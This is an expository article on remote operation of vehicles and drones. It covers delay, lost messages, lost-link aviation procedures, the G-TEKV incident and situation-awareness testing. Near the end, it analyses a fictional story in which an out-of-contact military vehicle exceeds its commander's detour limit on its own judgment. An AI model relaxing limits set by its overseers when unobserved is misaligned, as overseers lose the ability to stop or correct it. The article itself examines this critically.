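Zhang and colleagues tested drivers in a simulator at five levels of delay. The drivers could adapt to delays of up to 200 ms, and a system designed to compensate for the delay did not help them in that range. Above 200 ms, the system significantly reduced their completion times, their deviation from the centre of the lane and their steering effort. The 200 ms figure comes from one simulator and one set of tasks, so it is a rough guide and not a safety limit. It also does not account for emergencies, in which even a delay the driver has adapted to adds to the stopping distance.

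Variation in the delay matters as well as its average. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A driver can learn to compensate by steering ahead of the picture, but only if the delay stays constant. In Prakash and colleagues' simulations, the downlink delay varies between 169 and 300 ms. At 50 km/h, the car would be 2.3 to 4.2 m ahead of its position on the screen, and the driver could not tell exactly how far.

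### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator an estimate of where the vehicle is now, or of where it will be when the next command takes effect. Its software starts from the latest report and adds the expected effect of the commands sent since. If the drone was at 40 m and moving at 6 m/s in a report from half a second ago, and nobody has commanded an acceleration, the display shows it at 43 m. One common method is the Smith predictor, which O. J. Smith introduced in 1957.

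Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Dybvik in which a simple predictive display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20%. They also cite experiments by Zheng in which a mismatch between steering and the car's direction on the screen troubled operators more than a mismatch in speed.

A predictive display improves observation only to the extent that its model is correct. Suppose the model assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², but the road is icy and the car slows by only 2 m/s². The real car is then about 0.3 m ahead of the one on the screen with a delay of 0.3 s, and 3 m ahead with a delay of 1 s, so the braking looks more effective than it is. New reports correct the starting point of each prediction, but the error returns because the model still assumes the wrong deceleration.

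Prakash and colleagues say that predictions based on a vehicle model get worse on slippery roads and in crosswinds. Other predictors extrapolate from the delayed reports alone, but they take time to adjust when the vehicle's motion changes. Combining the two methods improves the results slightly.

Predictions also become less accurate further into the future. Zhang and colleagues collected simulator data from six drivers and used it to forecast the car's path. A model that assumed a constant rate of turn and constant acceleration was wrong by 0.33 m after half a second, 1.04 m after one second and 1.49 m after two. Their best model, which also used the driver's recent commands and a laser scan of the surroundings, reduced these errors to 0.18, 0.54 and 0.86 m. These models had to predict the driver's future commands, whereas a predictive display already has the commands that are on their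 way to the car.

Other people on the road send no such information. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that predicts the positions of both the car and other moving objects. It can extend the path of a cyclist already in view. But if a child steps out from behind a van after the camera takes its latest picture, no display can show the child until a new picture arrives.

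### Letting the vehicle make the fast corrections

Designers can also make the operator's commands less urgent. In Prakash and colleagues' method, the operator sends a series of target positions and headings instead of steering angles. Each target reaches the car about one second before the car is due there. A controller on board works out the steering and speed, and uses motion sensors to correct for wind or ice without waiting for the operator. In simulations with round-trip delays of 250 to 350 ms and speeds of 14 to 26 km/h, the delay had almost no effect on how well the car followed its path. The simulations used computer models of drivers, so the results do not show whether people would do as well.

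Majstorović and colleagues describe methods that leave even more to the vehicle. In one, the operator sends sections of path several metres long, and the vehicle stops at the end of a section if the next one has not arrived. In another, the operator clicks on points in a camera image or on a map, and the vehicle plans a route through them. The second method tolerates delay well, but the operator can do little to change the vehicle's behaviour at short notice, and the vehicle may repeatedly stop and start. Both methods reduce the operator's ability to redirect the vehicle fluently, which Christoffersen and Woods call directability.

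### How many reports must arrive

Networks send data in separate messages called packets. Some disappear because of radio errors or congestion. Others arrive so late that the receiver discards them because it already has newer data. Many internet services resend lost packets, but resending an old report is of little use once the machine's state has changed.

The share of reports an operator can tolerate losing depends on how quickly errors grow between reports. In a simple case, a machine's state is a single number, and any deviation grows by a factor of λ at each time step if the machine is left alone. An inverted pendulum, which is a rod balanced on its end, has a quantity that grows this way. Each report that arrives brings the estimate of the state close to the true value. When a report is lost, the error in the estimate also grows by a factor of λ, and the squared error grows by a factor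 of λ².

Let p be the probability that any one report arrives, independently of the others. A run of k missing reports has probability (1 − p)ᵏ and multiplies the squared error by λ²ᵏ. The average squared error is therefore a sum of terms proportional to

[(1 − p)λ²]ᵏ.

If (1 − p)λ² is less than 1, the terms shrink and the sum is finite. Otherwise the average error grows without limit. The critical arrival probability is thus

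p = 1 − 1/λ².

For λ = 1.2, more than 31% of the reports must arrive, and for λ = 2, more than 75%.

*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, by Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, proved that every unstable linear system that meets the usual conditions has a critical probability of this kind, including systems with many state variables. The paper adapts the Kalman filter, the standard method of estimating a state from noisy reports, to skip the correction whenever a report is missing. In one example, deviations grow by a factor of 1.25 per step, which gives a critical probability of 36%. Raising the probability of a report arriving from 30% to 40% cut the estimation error by a factor of roughly a thousand.

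With several state variables, λ is the growth factor of the fastest-growing one, and 1 − 1/λ² is only a lower bound on the critical probability. Sinopoli and colleagues showed that the bound is exact if every report determines the whole state, or if only one part of the state grows. In other cases the critical probability may be higher, partly because a system can be observable from all its reports but not from the ones that arrive. For example, if a load under a drone swings back and forth once every four seconds, reports sent every second reveal its motion, but not if the only ones that arrive are four seconds apart. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) therefore replaces observability with a stronger condition, non-degeneracy, which essentially requires that any sufficiently large set of reports be enough to determine the state.

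If deviations don't grow exponentially, as with the plain drone on a line, the critical probability is zero. Any chance above zero of each report arriving then keeps the average error finite in the long run, but that error may still be hundreds of metres. Exceeding the critical probability therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate enough for a task.

An average can also overstate the problem. With λ = 2 and an arrival probability of 70%, the average squared error grows without limit because of rare, very long gaps between reports. Yet at any moment there is a 97% chance that at least one of the last three reports has arrived. For a drone on a ten-minute flight, the probability that the error stays within a safe limit is more useful than the average. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010) study a measure of this kind in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*.

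Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a car drives behind a building. Hespanha and Mesquita give the condition for a link that switches between a good state, in which every report arrives, and a bad one, in which none does. For the average error to stay bounded, the probability that the link recovers at the next step after a loss must exceed 1 − 1/λ². If λ = 2, this threshold is 75%. The average error therefore grows without limit on a link that delivers 95% of reports but has only a 50% chance of recovering at each step after it fails. A link that loses 20% of its reports at random would meet the condition, because each report has an 80% chance of arriving.

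Sending each report over independent links reduces the problem. If a machine with λ = 2 uses two mobile networks that each lose 40% of reports at random, both copies are lost only 16% of the time. Either network alone would deliver 60% of reports, which is too few, but together they deliver 84%, which is enough. The gain disappears if both networks fail at once, as when a tunnel blocks both signals.

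### How many commands must arrive

*Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, by Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, extended the analysis to the uplink. The controller is an automatic program that receives the reports and calculates the commands. If a command is lost, the machine applies no input at that step, and any deviation grows by a factor of λ. If the command arrives, it can cancel the deviation. For a single state variable, the critical arrival probability for commands is therefore also 1 − 1/λ², as the duality between observation and control suggests.

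When several variables grow, the share of commands that must arrive depends on the number of separate inputs. Suppose one variable grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and another by a factor of 2. If the inputs can move every state variable independently, more than 75% of the commands must arrive, because only the fastest growth counts. If a single input has to control both, the growth factors multiply to 2.4, and the required share rises to 1 − 1/2.4², or about 83%. Both machines pass Kalman's test of controllability, but the one with a single input needs a more reliable uplink.

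Schenato and colleagues also model a real machine, a two-part arm that must balance upright with a motor only at its first joint. At 200 steps per second, it has two growing variables, which are multiplied by 1.061 and 1.033 at each step. By their formula, about 17% of the commands must arrive to keep the arm balanced. The share is small because the arm has little time to fall between commands.

If the controller knows which of its commands arrived, the delivery thresholds for reports and commands are independent, and the system has to meet both. A perfect uplink for commands cannot make up for a downlink that delivers too few reports, or vice versa.

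Designers also have to decide whether the machine applies no input or repeats the last command when no new command arrives. Schenato and colleagues compared the two in 10,000 simulated runs of a system with λ = 1.2 and half of the commands missing. Applying no input gave slightly better control and was less sensitive to the controller's settings, though they present this as an example, not a general rule. Hespanha and Mesquita describe a third option, in which every message includes several future commands. If the next message is lost, the machine uses the command it already has for that step.

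### Why acknowledgements matter

An acknowledgement is a short message from the machine confirming that a command arrived. It travels on the downlink, so it is part of what the operator observes, but it gives information about the uplink.

Suppose a drone's operator sends a command to increase its speed by 4 m/s, and such commands arrive 90% of the time. If an acknowledgement comes back at once, the operator knows whether the drone has sped up. Without one, the operator's best estimate of the increase is 3.6 m/s, which is wrong because the true increase is either 4 or 0 m/s. The command therefore adds a typical error of 1.2 m/s to the estimate of the drone's speed, and a command half as large would add half as much error.

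If commands arrive with probability ν, an unacknowledged command of size u adds ν(1 − ν)u² to the variance of the estimate. The separation principle, which allows engineers to design the estimator and the controller independently, depends on commands having no such effect. Schenato and colleagues proved that the principle still holds when every command is acknowledged within the same time step, even if many reports and commands are lost. It fails without acknowledgements, because a strong command may steer the machine better but make the estimate of its state less certain. The best command has to balance these two effects, and in general no simple formula gives it.

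The arrival thresholds also become linked. Let γ be the arrival probability for reports. Without acknowledgements, and if every report that arrives gives the exact state, keeping the machine under control requires

λ²(γ + ν − 2γν) < γ + ν − γν.

This condition is always necessary, and it is sufficient if the inputs can move every state variable independently. If all the reports arrive (γ = 1), it reduces to the earlier threshold for commands, because the next report shows whether the command worked and so serves as an acknowledgement. If some reports are missing, a larger share of commands must arrive. For λ = 2 and γ = 80%, that share rises from 75% to 92%.

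The table gives the requirement when the uplink and the downlink are equally reliable and the machine has one state variable:

| Growth per step, λ | Share that must arrive in each direction, with acknowledgements | Share that must arrive in each direction, without acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 71% |
| 2 | 75% | 86% |

Schenato and colleagues found that when message losses are moderate, control without acknowledgements works about as well as control with them and needs a simpler communication system. Acknowledgements can also be lost, which brings back the uncertainty they were meant to remove. If this happens often, Hespanha and Mesquita recommend placing the controller next to the motors.

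In Schenato and colleagues' model, the machine carries out every command that arrives. In practice, a radio can acknowledge a "brake" command even though the brakes have failed. The valve light at Three Mile Island similarly showed the command to close the valve rather than the valve's actual position. An interface can avoid this confusion by showing separately whether a command was sent, whether it arrived, and whether sensors have detected its effect.

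### The data-rate theorem

Even if every message arrives on time, a message may contain too little information. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, ask for the lowest rate, in bits per unit of time, at which feedback can stabilise a system. For linear systems, the answer is the data-rate theorem. As Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, state it, stabilisation is possible if and only if the rate R, in bits per step, satisfies

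R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the sum includes every part of the state that grows, and λᵢ is its growth factor.

If a machine has one state variable and λ = 2, and the controller knows its position to within an 8 m range, that range grows to 16 m one step later. A one-bit report can identify which half of the range the machine is in, which brings the range back to 8 m. One bit per step therefore only keeps the uncertainty constant, and the controller needs more to reduce it or to deal with disturbances. For λ = 1.2, the limit is 0.26 bits per step, or about one bit every four steps. If the controller is remote, the downlink and the uplink must each exceed the limit, because the information has to pass through both.

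Observation and control each require a separate minimum rate of information. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves one condition for estimating an unstable state with a bounded average error and another for stabilising it. Both conditions concern how fast the sensor readings provide information about the growing part of the state.

A video link carries millions of bits per second, more than the theorem's minimum, so the theorem does not explain why remote driving is difficult. That minimum is the rate needed for stability alone. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that it does not depend on the size of the random disturbances, but that the rate needed for a given quality of control does. To brake in time for a child, a remote driver needs a timely picture of the child, which takes far more data than keeping an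 error from growing.

The theorem also does not carry over directly to strongly nonlinear machines. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that keeping a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods solve all three for linear systems. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that after a fault a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong course.

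### What changes when a person is in control

The critical probabilities, the results on acknowledgements and the data-rate theorem all assume an automatic controller that has an exact model of the machine, stores every report it receives, detects which ones are missing, and calculates its next command immediately. The simulator results on delays above and below 200 ms come from tests on people.

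The thresholds apply even to the best possible estimator and controller, so a person with the same reports and commands cannot do better. A person may also fail when the thresholds are met, because people need time to react. If a deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, with ten steps per second, it becomes about six times as large during a one-second reaction. Designers therefore have an onboard computer balance an unstable machine and give the operator slower decisions, such as where it should go.

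People can also anticipate and change the task, which the theorems leave out. An operator who notices that the video is stuttering can slow from 50 to 25 km/h, which halves the distance the car covers during each delay. The driver models in Prakash and colleagues' simulations could not adapt in this way, because the researchers kept the models' settings fixed to make the effect of the delay visible. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* likewise began with a simple automatic controller in place of the operator. It then put people at the wheel, because the controller could not reproduce human prediction, adaptation or reaction time, and raised the command delay to as much as 500 ms.

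Human performance also causes problems in remote driving. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions on city streets in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. It recommends targeted training.

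## Human oversight after the data link fails

An operator who loses some messages can still correct the machine with the ones that get through. If the link fails completely, the operator has only the last report to rely on, and the machine can receive no instructions beyond those already in its memory.

Suppose the data link fails while a drone is flying straight ahead, and the operator knows its speed to within 1 m/s. After ten seconds, the operator's estimate of its position could be off by 10 m, and after five minutes by 300 m. A slight change in the wind that slowed the drone by 0.01 m/s every second could add another 450 m over the five minutes. The operator is now predicting the drone's position rather than observing it, with no new reports to correct the prediction.

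If the operator knows the route, an autopilot limits the error in their estimate of the drone's position. The drone corrects for crosswinds with its own sensors, so the operator knows which line it is flying along, but not how far it has travelled.

Control also changes when the link fails, because the autopilot can only steer towards goals that someone chose earlier. Those goals can include responses to events that someone foresaw, such as landing at the nearest site if the battery falls below 20%. But if a football match starts on the landing site after the link fails, the operator cannot send the drone elsewhere, even if they can see the match.

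### ICAO's stages of a lost link

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has written standards for the command link of remotely piloted aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a consultation draft, reproduces them. In the normal state, the link works well enough for the remote pilot to manage the flight safely and in time. An interruption begins when the link is unavailable or intermittent, has too much delay, or delivers unreliable data. If the interruption lasts longer than a set limit, called the *decision time*, the aircraft enters the lost-link state. A link can therefore count as lost while messages are still arriving, if they arrive too late to be useful.

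The standards give no figure for the decision time and require only that it suit the airspace. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes a 2020 ICAO working paper that used 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere. A brief dropout can trigger the fallback behaviour unnecessarily if the decision time is short, but a longer decision time lets the aircraft fly further before anyone treats it as out of contact.

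If the link recovers within the decision time, the aircraft returns to the normal state. Once it has entered the lost-link state, the link must recover and the pilot must take some action to bring it back. This presumably keeps the aircraft from returning to remote control before someone is ready to fly it.

The standards partly distinguish the two directions of the link. They require an automatic monitor to alert the pilot if either the aircraft or the ground station stops transmitting or receiving, which could help the pilot tell whether reports or commands have failed. They also rank flight-control messages first in priority, telemetry about flight safety fourth, and routine telemetry sixth, so flight-control messages take precedence over most reporting on a crowded link.

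ICAO adopted these standards in March 2021, and they become applicable on 26 November 2026. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) turns the same provisions into national regulations that take effect on that date. The procedures are complete, but much of the technical part is unfinished. In the Fijian text, the chapters on satellite and ground-based radio systems contain only the words "To be developed".

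### One loss from start to finish

Suppose a small cargo aircraft is cruising between two cities at 160 knots (about 82 m/s) when its link fails in both directions. The decision time is four minutes. The table follows a breakdown of lost-link events that the company Cavan Solutions prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and that Sakakeeny and colleagues use.

| Time since the last message | Distance flown | What happens |
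|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 82 m | The aircraft continues on its route, and the pilot's last report is still nearly right |
| 30 s | 2.5 km | Near an airport, the aircraft would now enter the lost-link state; between cities, it waits |
| 4 min | 20 km | The aircraft enters the lost-link state and changes its transponder code to 7400 |
| 4 to 10 min | 20 to 49 km | It stays on its current route while controllers find out where it will go next and move other traffic |
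| 10 min | 49 km | It begins its fallback route, such as a diversion to another airport |
| 15 min | 74 km | The link returns, and the pilot and controllers agree how the aircraft will rejoin its flight plan |

The link returns after 15 minutes in this example, but it might never return. The six minutes between the code and the turn allow for the slowest timetable recommended in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), an FAA study of air traffic controllers.

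The transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control, does not depend on the command link. Controllers can therefore follow the aircraft when its pilot can't, and tell the pilot by telephone where it is. This restores some observation, but still no one can send the aircraft a command.

Under an FAA notice that Thompson and colleagues cite, "lost link" covers a failure of either the uplink or the downlink, so a controller cannot tell from the lost-link code, 7400, which one has failed. The pilot may still have a full set of instruments or may know nothing about the flight.

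### How long air traffic controllers need

Nobody can redirect an aircraft that has lost its link, so controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way. In the en route study, Thompson and colleagues asked ten controllers to manage simulated high-altitude traffic over the western United States. They varied three things:

- The controller learned the aircraft's fallback route either one or four minutes after it began showing code 7400.
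- The aircraft turned onto that route either two or four minutes later.
- The route reached the controller on a printed sheet, as an automatic message to the workstation, or by voice from the remote pilot.

The controllers then entered the new route into their system, which needs it to predict conflicts with other aircraft. How they received it made a large difference:

| How the route arrived | Average time to finish entering it | Workload from the lost link (1 to 10) |
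|---|---|---|
| Automatic message | 63 s | 3.5 |
| Printed sheet | 110 s | 5.4 |
| Voice from the pilot | 228 s | 5.8 |

When the aircraft turned after only two minutes, many controllers had not finished entering the route. Controllers also rated the safety of operations lower when the pilot called after one minute (6.9 out of 10) than after four (8.5).

The controllers said they could wait up to four minutes for the route, although they preferred to wait only one. They wanted at least four more minutes before the aircraft turned. The study recommends giving them the route within two minutes and allowing no turn for at least four minutes after that, particularly if they do not receive the route automatically. The sample of ten controllers was small, and they worked without the assistant who often shares the job at real centres. They also rated safety and workload themselves.

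There is less room for such a delay near an airport. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers 15 nautical miles in six minutes, half the distance from the edge of the terminal area to the runway. One solution is to tell controllers the route before the link fails. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) added lost-link routes to published arrival and departure procedures. Five pairs of controllers tried them in a simulator and rated them effective.

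In the terminal study, Thompson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which controllers cared more about knowing what an aircraft would do than about which procedure it followed. They accept that procedures may need to differ between airports, for example in whether the aircraft makes a holding turn before coming back to land, but they want them to be consistent within each airport.

### Choosing a route in advance

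A route that controllers can predict may still cause them a lot of work. Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA simulated 99 flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas by a single-engine Cessna without a working data link. They added these to the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights from the morning of 18 January 2022.

Nine routes had eleven flights each, ten minutes apart. On four routes, the Cessna continued its original flight plan. On another four, it followed existing lost-link guidance, including a 2023 document from the standards body RTCA. Under that guidance, an aircraft that has not yet joined a standard arrival route completes its last clearance, flies directly to the start of the published landing approach, and lands. The ninth route went around the busiest airspace.

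The researchers counted how many other aircraft came within 1,000 feet (305 m) vertically and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) horizontally of each Cessna. The table shows the median for each route.

| Arriving from | Original flight plan | Existing lost-link procedure | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 3 | 3 | Not tested |
| Southwest | 2 | 3 | Not tested |
| Northeast | 3 | 3 | Not tested |
| Southeast | 5 | 6 | 3 |

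When the Cessna came from the southeast, the lost-link procedure took it directly over Dallas Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The detour halved the number of aircraft the Cessna came too close to. When it came from the northwest, the procedure and the flight plan followed the same route, so the results had to match.

The recorded aircraft could not react, so each one counted is an aircraft that a controller or pilot would have had to move, not a near-collision that would have happened in reality. The simulation covered only one busy morning, and counts for flights on the same route varied widely, from none to eight in the most extreme case. A difference of one between two medians therefore means little. The difference between six and three is more convincing because it has an obvious cause. The Cessna spent about 29 minutes within 30 nautical miles of Dallas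 Fort Worth on the direct route and less than 7 minutes on the detour.

Sakakeeny and colleagues want lost-link procedures to be predictable, to work in many situations, and to get the aircraft safely to the ground even if conditions such as the weather change. The straight-line route across Dallas was easy to predict, but it disrupted the most traffic. Someone has to choose the procedure before the flight, without knowing how busy the airspace will be if the link fails.

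### The G-TEKV incident

On 17 January 2023, the unmanned aircraft G-TEKV lost its data link over the English Channel while supporting the UK Border Force. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2023), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, classes this as a serious incident rather than an accident. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft was undamaged.

G-TEKV was using a satellite link for commands, telemetry and video, with a second satellite channel on standby. The main link dropped out at about 13:46, after eight hours of flight. The aircraft switched to its return-to-home mode and flew a holding pattern on a preset route. About two minutes later, the backup channel came online, and the pilot flew the aircraft closer to home to get within range of other links.

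The AAIB does not describe the pilot's screen, but its account of what each link carried allows a rough reconstruction:

| Time | Working links | What the pilot could probably see | Could the pilot send commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13:46 | Main satellite link | Telemetry and video | Yes |
| 13:46 to 13:48 | None | Nothing sent over the link | No |
| From 13:48 | Backup satellite channel | Little or no telemetry, and no video | Yes |
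| Nearer home | Backup channel, direct radio and 4G | More telemetry, if these links carried it | Yes |
| From 14:16 | Main satellite link and others | Telemetry and video | Yes |

The backup channel gave priority to commands and could not transmit data. If that description is complete, the pilot regained control at 13:48 but not a normal view of the aircraft. Voyager 1's engineers were in a similar situation in late 2023, but for months rather than minutes. G-TEKV's pilot must have had some idea of where the aircraft was to fly it towards home, possibly from the position its transponder broadcast.

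The loss also shows that one fault can stop both directions of a link. The fault was in the transmitting side of the satellite antenna, but it made the satellite terminal log out, which stopped communication both ways. The engineers replaced the antenna without finding the exact fault.

The fallback behaviour worked as planned, partly because the aircraft stayed inside a temporary danger area, a block of airspace set aside for such flights. The company that built and flew it agrees each lost-link route with air traffic control before take-off and can change the route during the flight. As a condition of permission to fly, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority required a mechanism that would make the aircraft land if its command link or another control system failed.

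After the incident, the company said future versions would switch on the backup channel automatically when fewer than two command links were available. With this change, G-TEKV's backup would have been on before the main link failed.

### Braking when the link fails

An aircraft that loses its link can usually keep flying for a while, and a car that can drive itself may be able to pull over and wait for remote staff. But a remotely driven car may have no software that can drive it safely, so its designers often make it brake to a stop as soon as the connection fails. Brettin, Braun and colleagues argue in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that this is unsafe in city traffic because the driver behind, who could see a red light or a child in the road, cannot see a lost connection and so has no warning.

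Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes at 3.4 m/s². The driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car travels 28 m before braking, so it needs a gap of at least 28 m to avoid a collision. If the car in front brakes half as hard and the second car still brakes at 3.4 m/s², a gap of about 7 m is enough.

Brettin and colleagues tested this in simulations that started from about 186,000 scenes of one vehicle following another, taken from drone recordings of a straight city road. In each simulation, the front vehicle lost its connection and braked. They used two models of the rear driver, so most results in the table are ranges.

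| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages are not crash rates for real roads, because many of the scenes are successive moments from the same drive, and the simulation does not account for how often connections fail or how often another car is close behind. In the simulation, the drivers behind could brake but not swerve. Still, the result shows that ordinary gaps between cars are often too short for an unexpected stop.

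From 50 km/h, gentler braking increases the stopping distance from 28 m to about 56 m. Throughout that distance, nobody is watching the road ahead, and the car may leave its lane. Brettin and colleagues also reject ordinary driver-assistance systems as a substitute, because these need a driver to supervise them. Automatic emergency braking can reduce the harm from an imminent crash, but it can't drive the car.

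Another approach, the "free corridor", comes from researchers in Munich. The operator's screen shows the path the car would follow while stopping if the link failed, and the operator drives so that this path stays clear. By driving this way, the operator continually updates the instructions the car would follow without a link, so they are only moments old when the link fails. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van could still step into the corridor, and the corridor does not protect the driver behind.

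The rules leave much of this to the companies. According to Brettin and colleagues, Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving requires a system, separate from automatic emergency braking, that can bring the car into a low-risk condition, but does not specify what that system must be able to do. The Law Commission of England and Wales warned in 2023 that a car that stops in its lane after losing its connection might be hit from behind. It recommended that companies explain in their safety case how they would reduce this risk. Like ICAO's standards, both call for a plan for a lost link but do not prescribe one manoeuvre for every situation.

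### Do instructions given in advance count as human control?

Once the link fails, people can influence the machine only through the instructions they gave it earlier. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that this can be enough for military robots. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a standard often proposed for autonomous weapons. They take that standard to mean that a person directly oversees a system, understands enough of what it is doing, and has the time and means to intervene.

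Their main practical argument is that an enemy will try to break the link, so a standard that depends on constant contact may be impossible to meet in battle. Waiting for a person to intervene also gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines useful. Armies already use mission command to work with people who are out of contact. The commander explains the purpose of the mission, sets limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Under meaningful human command, a machine would receive its orders in the same way.

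Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, whose version is closer to a fixed set of instructions. Devitt proposed directives that define in advance what a system may do in various situations. They were inspired by the documents in which patients state what care they want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their own version with a fictional story in which an unmanned vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway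 through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. The vehicle put saving the soldier ahead of the limit, as a good human subordinate might have done. But when the vehicle made the decision, the commander could neither see what it was doing nor stop it. If the commander had known that enemy troops had just moved onto the detour, they would have refused approval, but too late to stop the vehicle.

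Prior instructions arguably do not amount to control, because circumstances can change after someone gives the order. The operator may learn of the change and still be unable to act on it. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons left this problem unresolved for targets selected before the link failed.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty on the battlefield makes a commander's intent a less effective guide for machines, and that complex surroundings make a machine more likely to misinterpret its orders or exceed its limits. They propose training people and machines together, testing the machines beforehand, and building legal and ethical constraints into how the machines make decisions. These measures may make a bad decision less likely, but they do not let anyone reverse one while the link is down.

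Another response is to limit where a machine may act, how long its orders remain valid, and what it may do. A time limit makes it less likely that the situation has changed by the time the machine acts. If nobody is within 1 km of a drone's landing site when the operator orders it to land there, someone on foot would need about 12 minutes to reach the site. An order that expires after 10 minutes would therefore be fairly safe for pedestrians, but much less safe near a road, where a car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in 72 seconds.

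Limiting the area in which a drone may fly reduces the number of changes that can affect it. In five minutes, a drone flying at 20 m/s could reach any point within 6 km, but if it must stay inside an empty field, events elsewhere hardly matter. G-TEKV's danger area served the same purpose over the Channel. Limiting a drone's actions reduces the harm that an outdated order can cause. A drone that may only circle and then land at a guarded site can rely on older information than one that may also drop a parcel.

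Prior instructions with tight limits can keep a machine acceptably safe for a while, but the operator can't control it during that time because no command can reach it. The operator exercised control before the link failed, and the effects of that control last as long as the assumptions behind the instructions hold. The instructions also make it easier to establish who was responsible, which is one of the main things Hepworth and colleagues want from human command, though a person can be responsible for instructions without being able to change them.

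Limits also help only if the machine keeps to them when out of contact. The vehicle in the story relaxed its 5% limit when nobody could check the decision. The soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited at the fallen tree, so a rigid limit would not clearly have been better. The commander could have covered this case in the original order, for example by allowing a detour of up to 10% if the vehicle could not make contact and telling it what to do if every detour was longer.

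## Testing whether operators can observe and intervene

Instructions and limits set in advance cover the time when nobody can reach the machine. While the link works, safety may depend on an operator noticing a fault and correcting it. Staging a fault in a simulator and counting how often the operator prevents the harm tests both abilities together, so a failure doesn't show which one was lacking. Suppose a simulated delivery drone crashes after its battery overheats. The operator may have missed the temperature reading, or may have seen it but not found the landing command in time.

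Observability and controllability need separate tests because testers can otherwise confuse the two. If a drone's battery overheats and the operator sees it but has no useful command to give, testers who treat a command as the only sign of noticing will wrongly conclude that the operator missed the fault. If testers instead announce that the battery is about to overheat and then measure how well the operator lands the drone, the operator may pass even if the display shows no temperature.

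### Freezing the simulation

The best-known test of observation is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s (Bury, Khalique and Kaminski, *Bridging the gap*, 2024). The tester stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions about the situation. The simulation then continues until the next stop.

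The questions cover all three parts of situation awareness: perception, understanding and projection. The tester scores each answer against the simulator's own record. For the drone, the questions and one operator's results over ten freezes might look like this:

| Part of awareness | Question | What counts as correct | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How high is the drone? | Within 10 m of the recorded height | 9 |
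| Understanding | Why has it stopped? | The reason recorded by its software | 7 |
| Projection | What will it do in the next 30 seconds? | What it does when the simulation continues | 4 |

The operator answered 20 of the 30 questions correctly, or 67%. More importantly, the operator usually knows where the drone is but not what it will do next, which the total doesn't show. The tester also has to allow for guessing. If the projection question offered only two answers, someone who guessed every time would get about five out of ten right.

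Designers can use Vinod and colleagues' index to check whether a display contains the information an operator needs, while SAGAT tests whether the operator has taken it in.

### What a freeze can distort

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that the need for freezes limits SAGAT's use in real-world settings. For example, nobody can freeze a real ship in a busy strait.

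Freezing can also disturb the task in a simulator. It interrupts the operator's planning, and after one or two freezes the operator knows what kind of question to expect. Someone who has had to state the drone's height may start memorising it and watch the landing site less.

Blanking the screens also turns the questions into a test of memory. An operator who can find the drone's height at a glance but doesn't remember it would fail the question, even though the drone may be observable to them.

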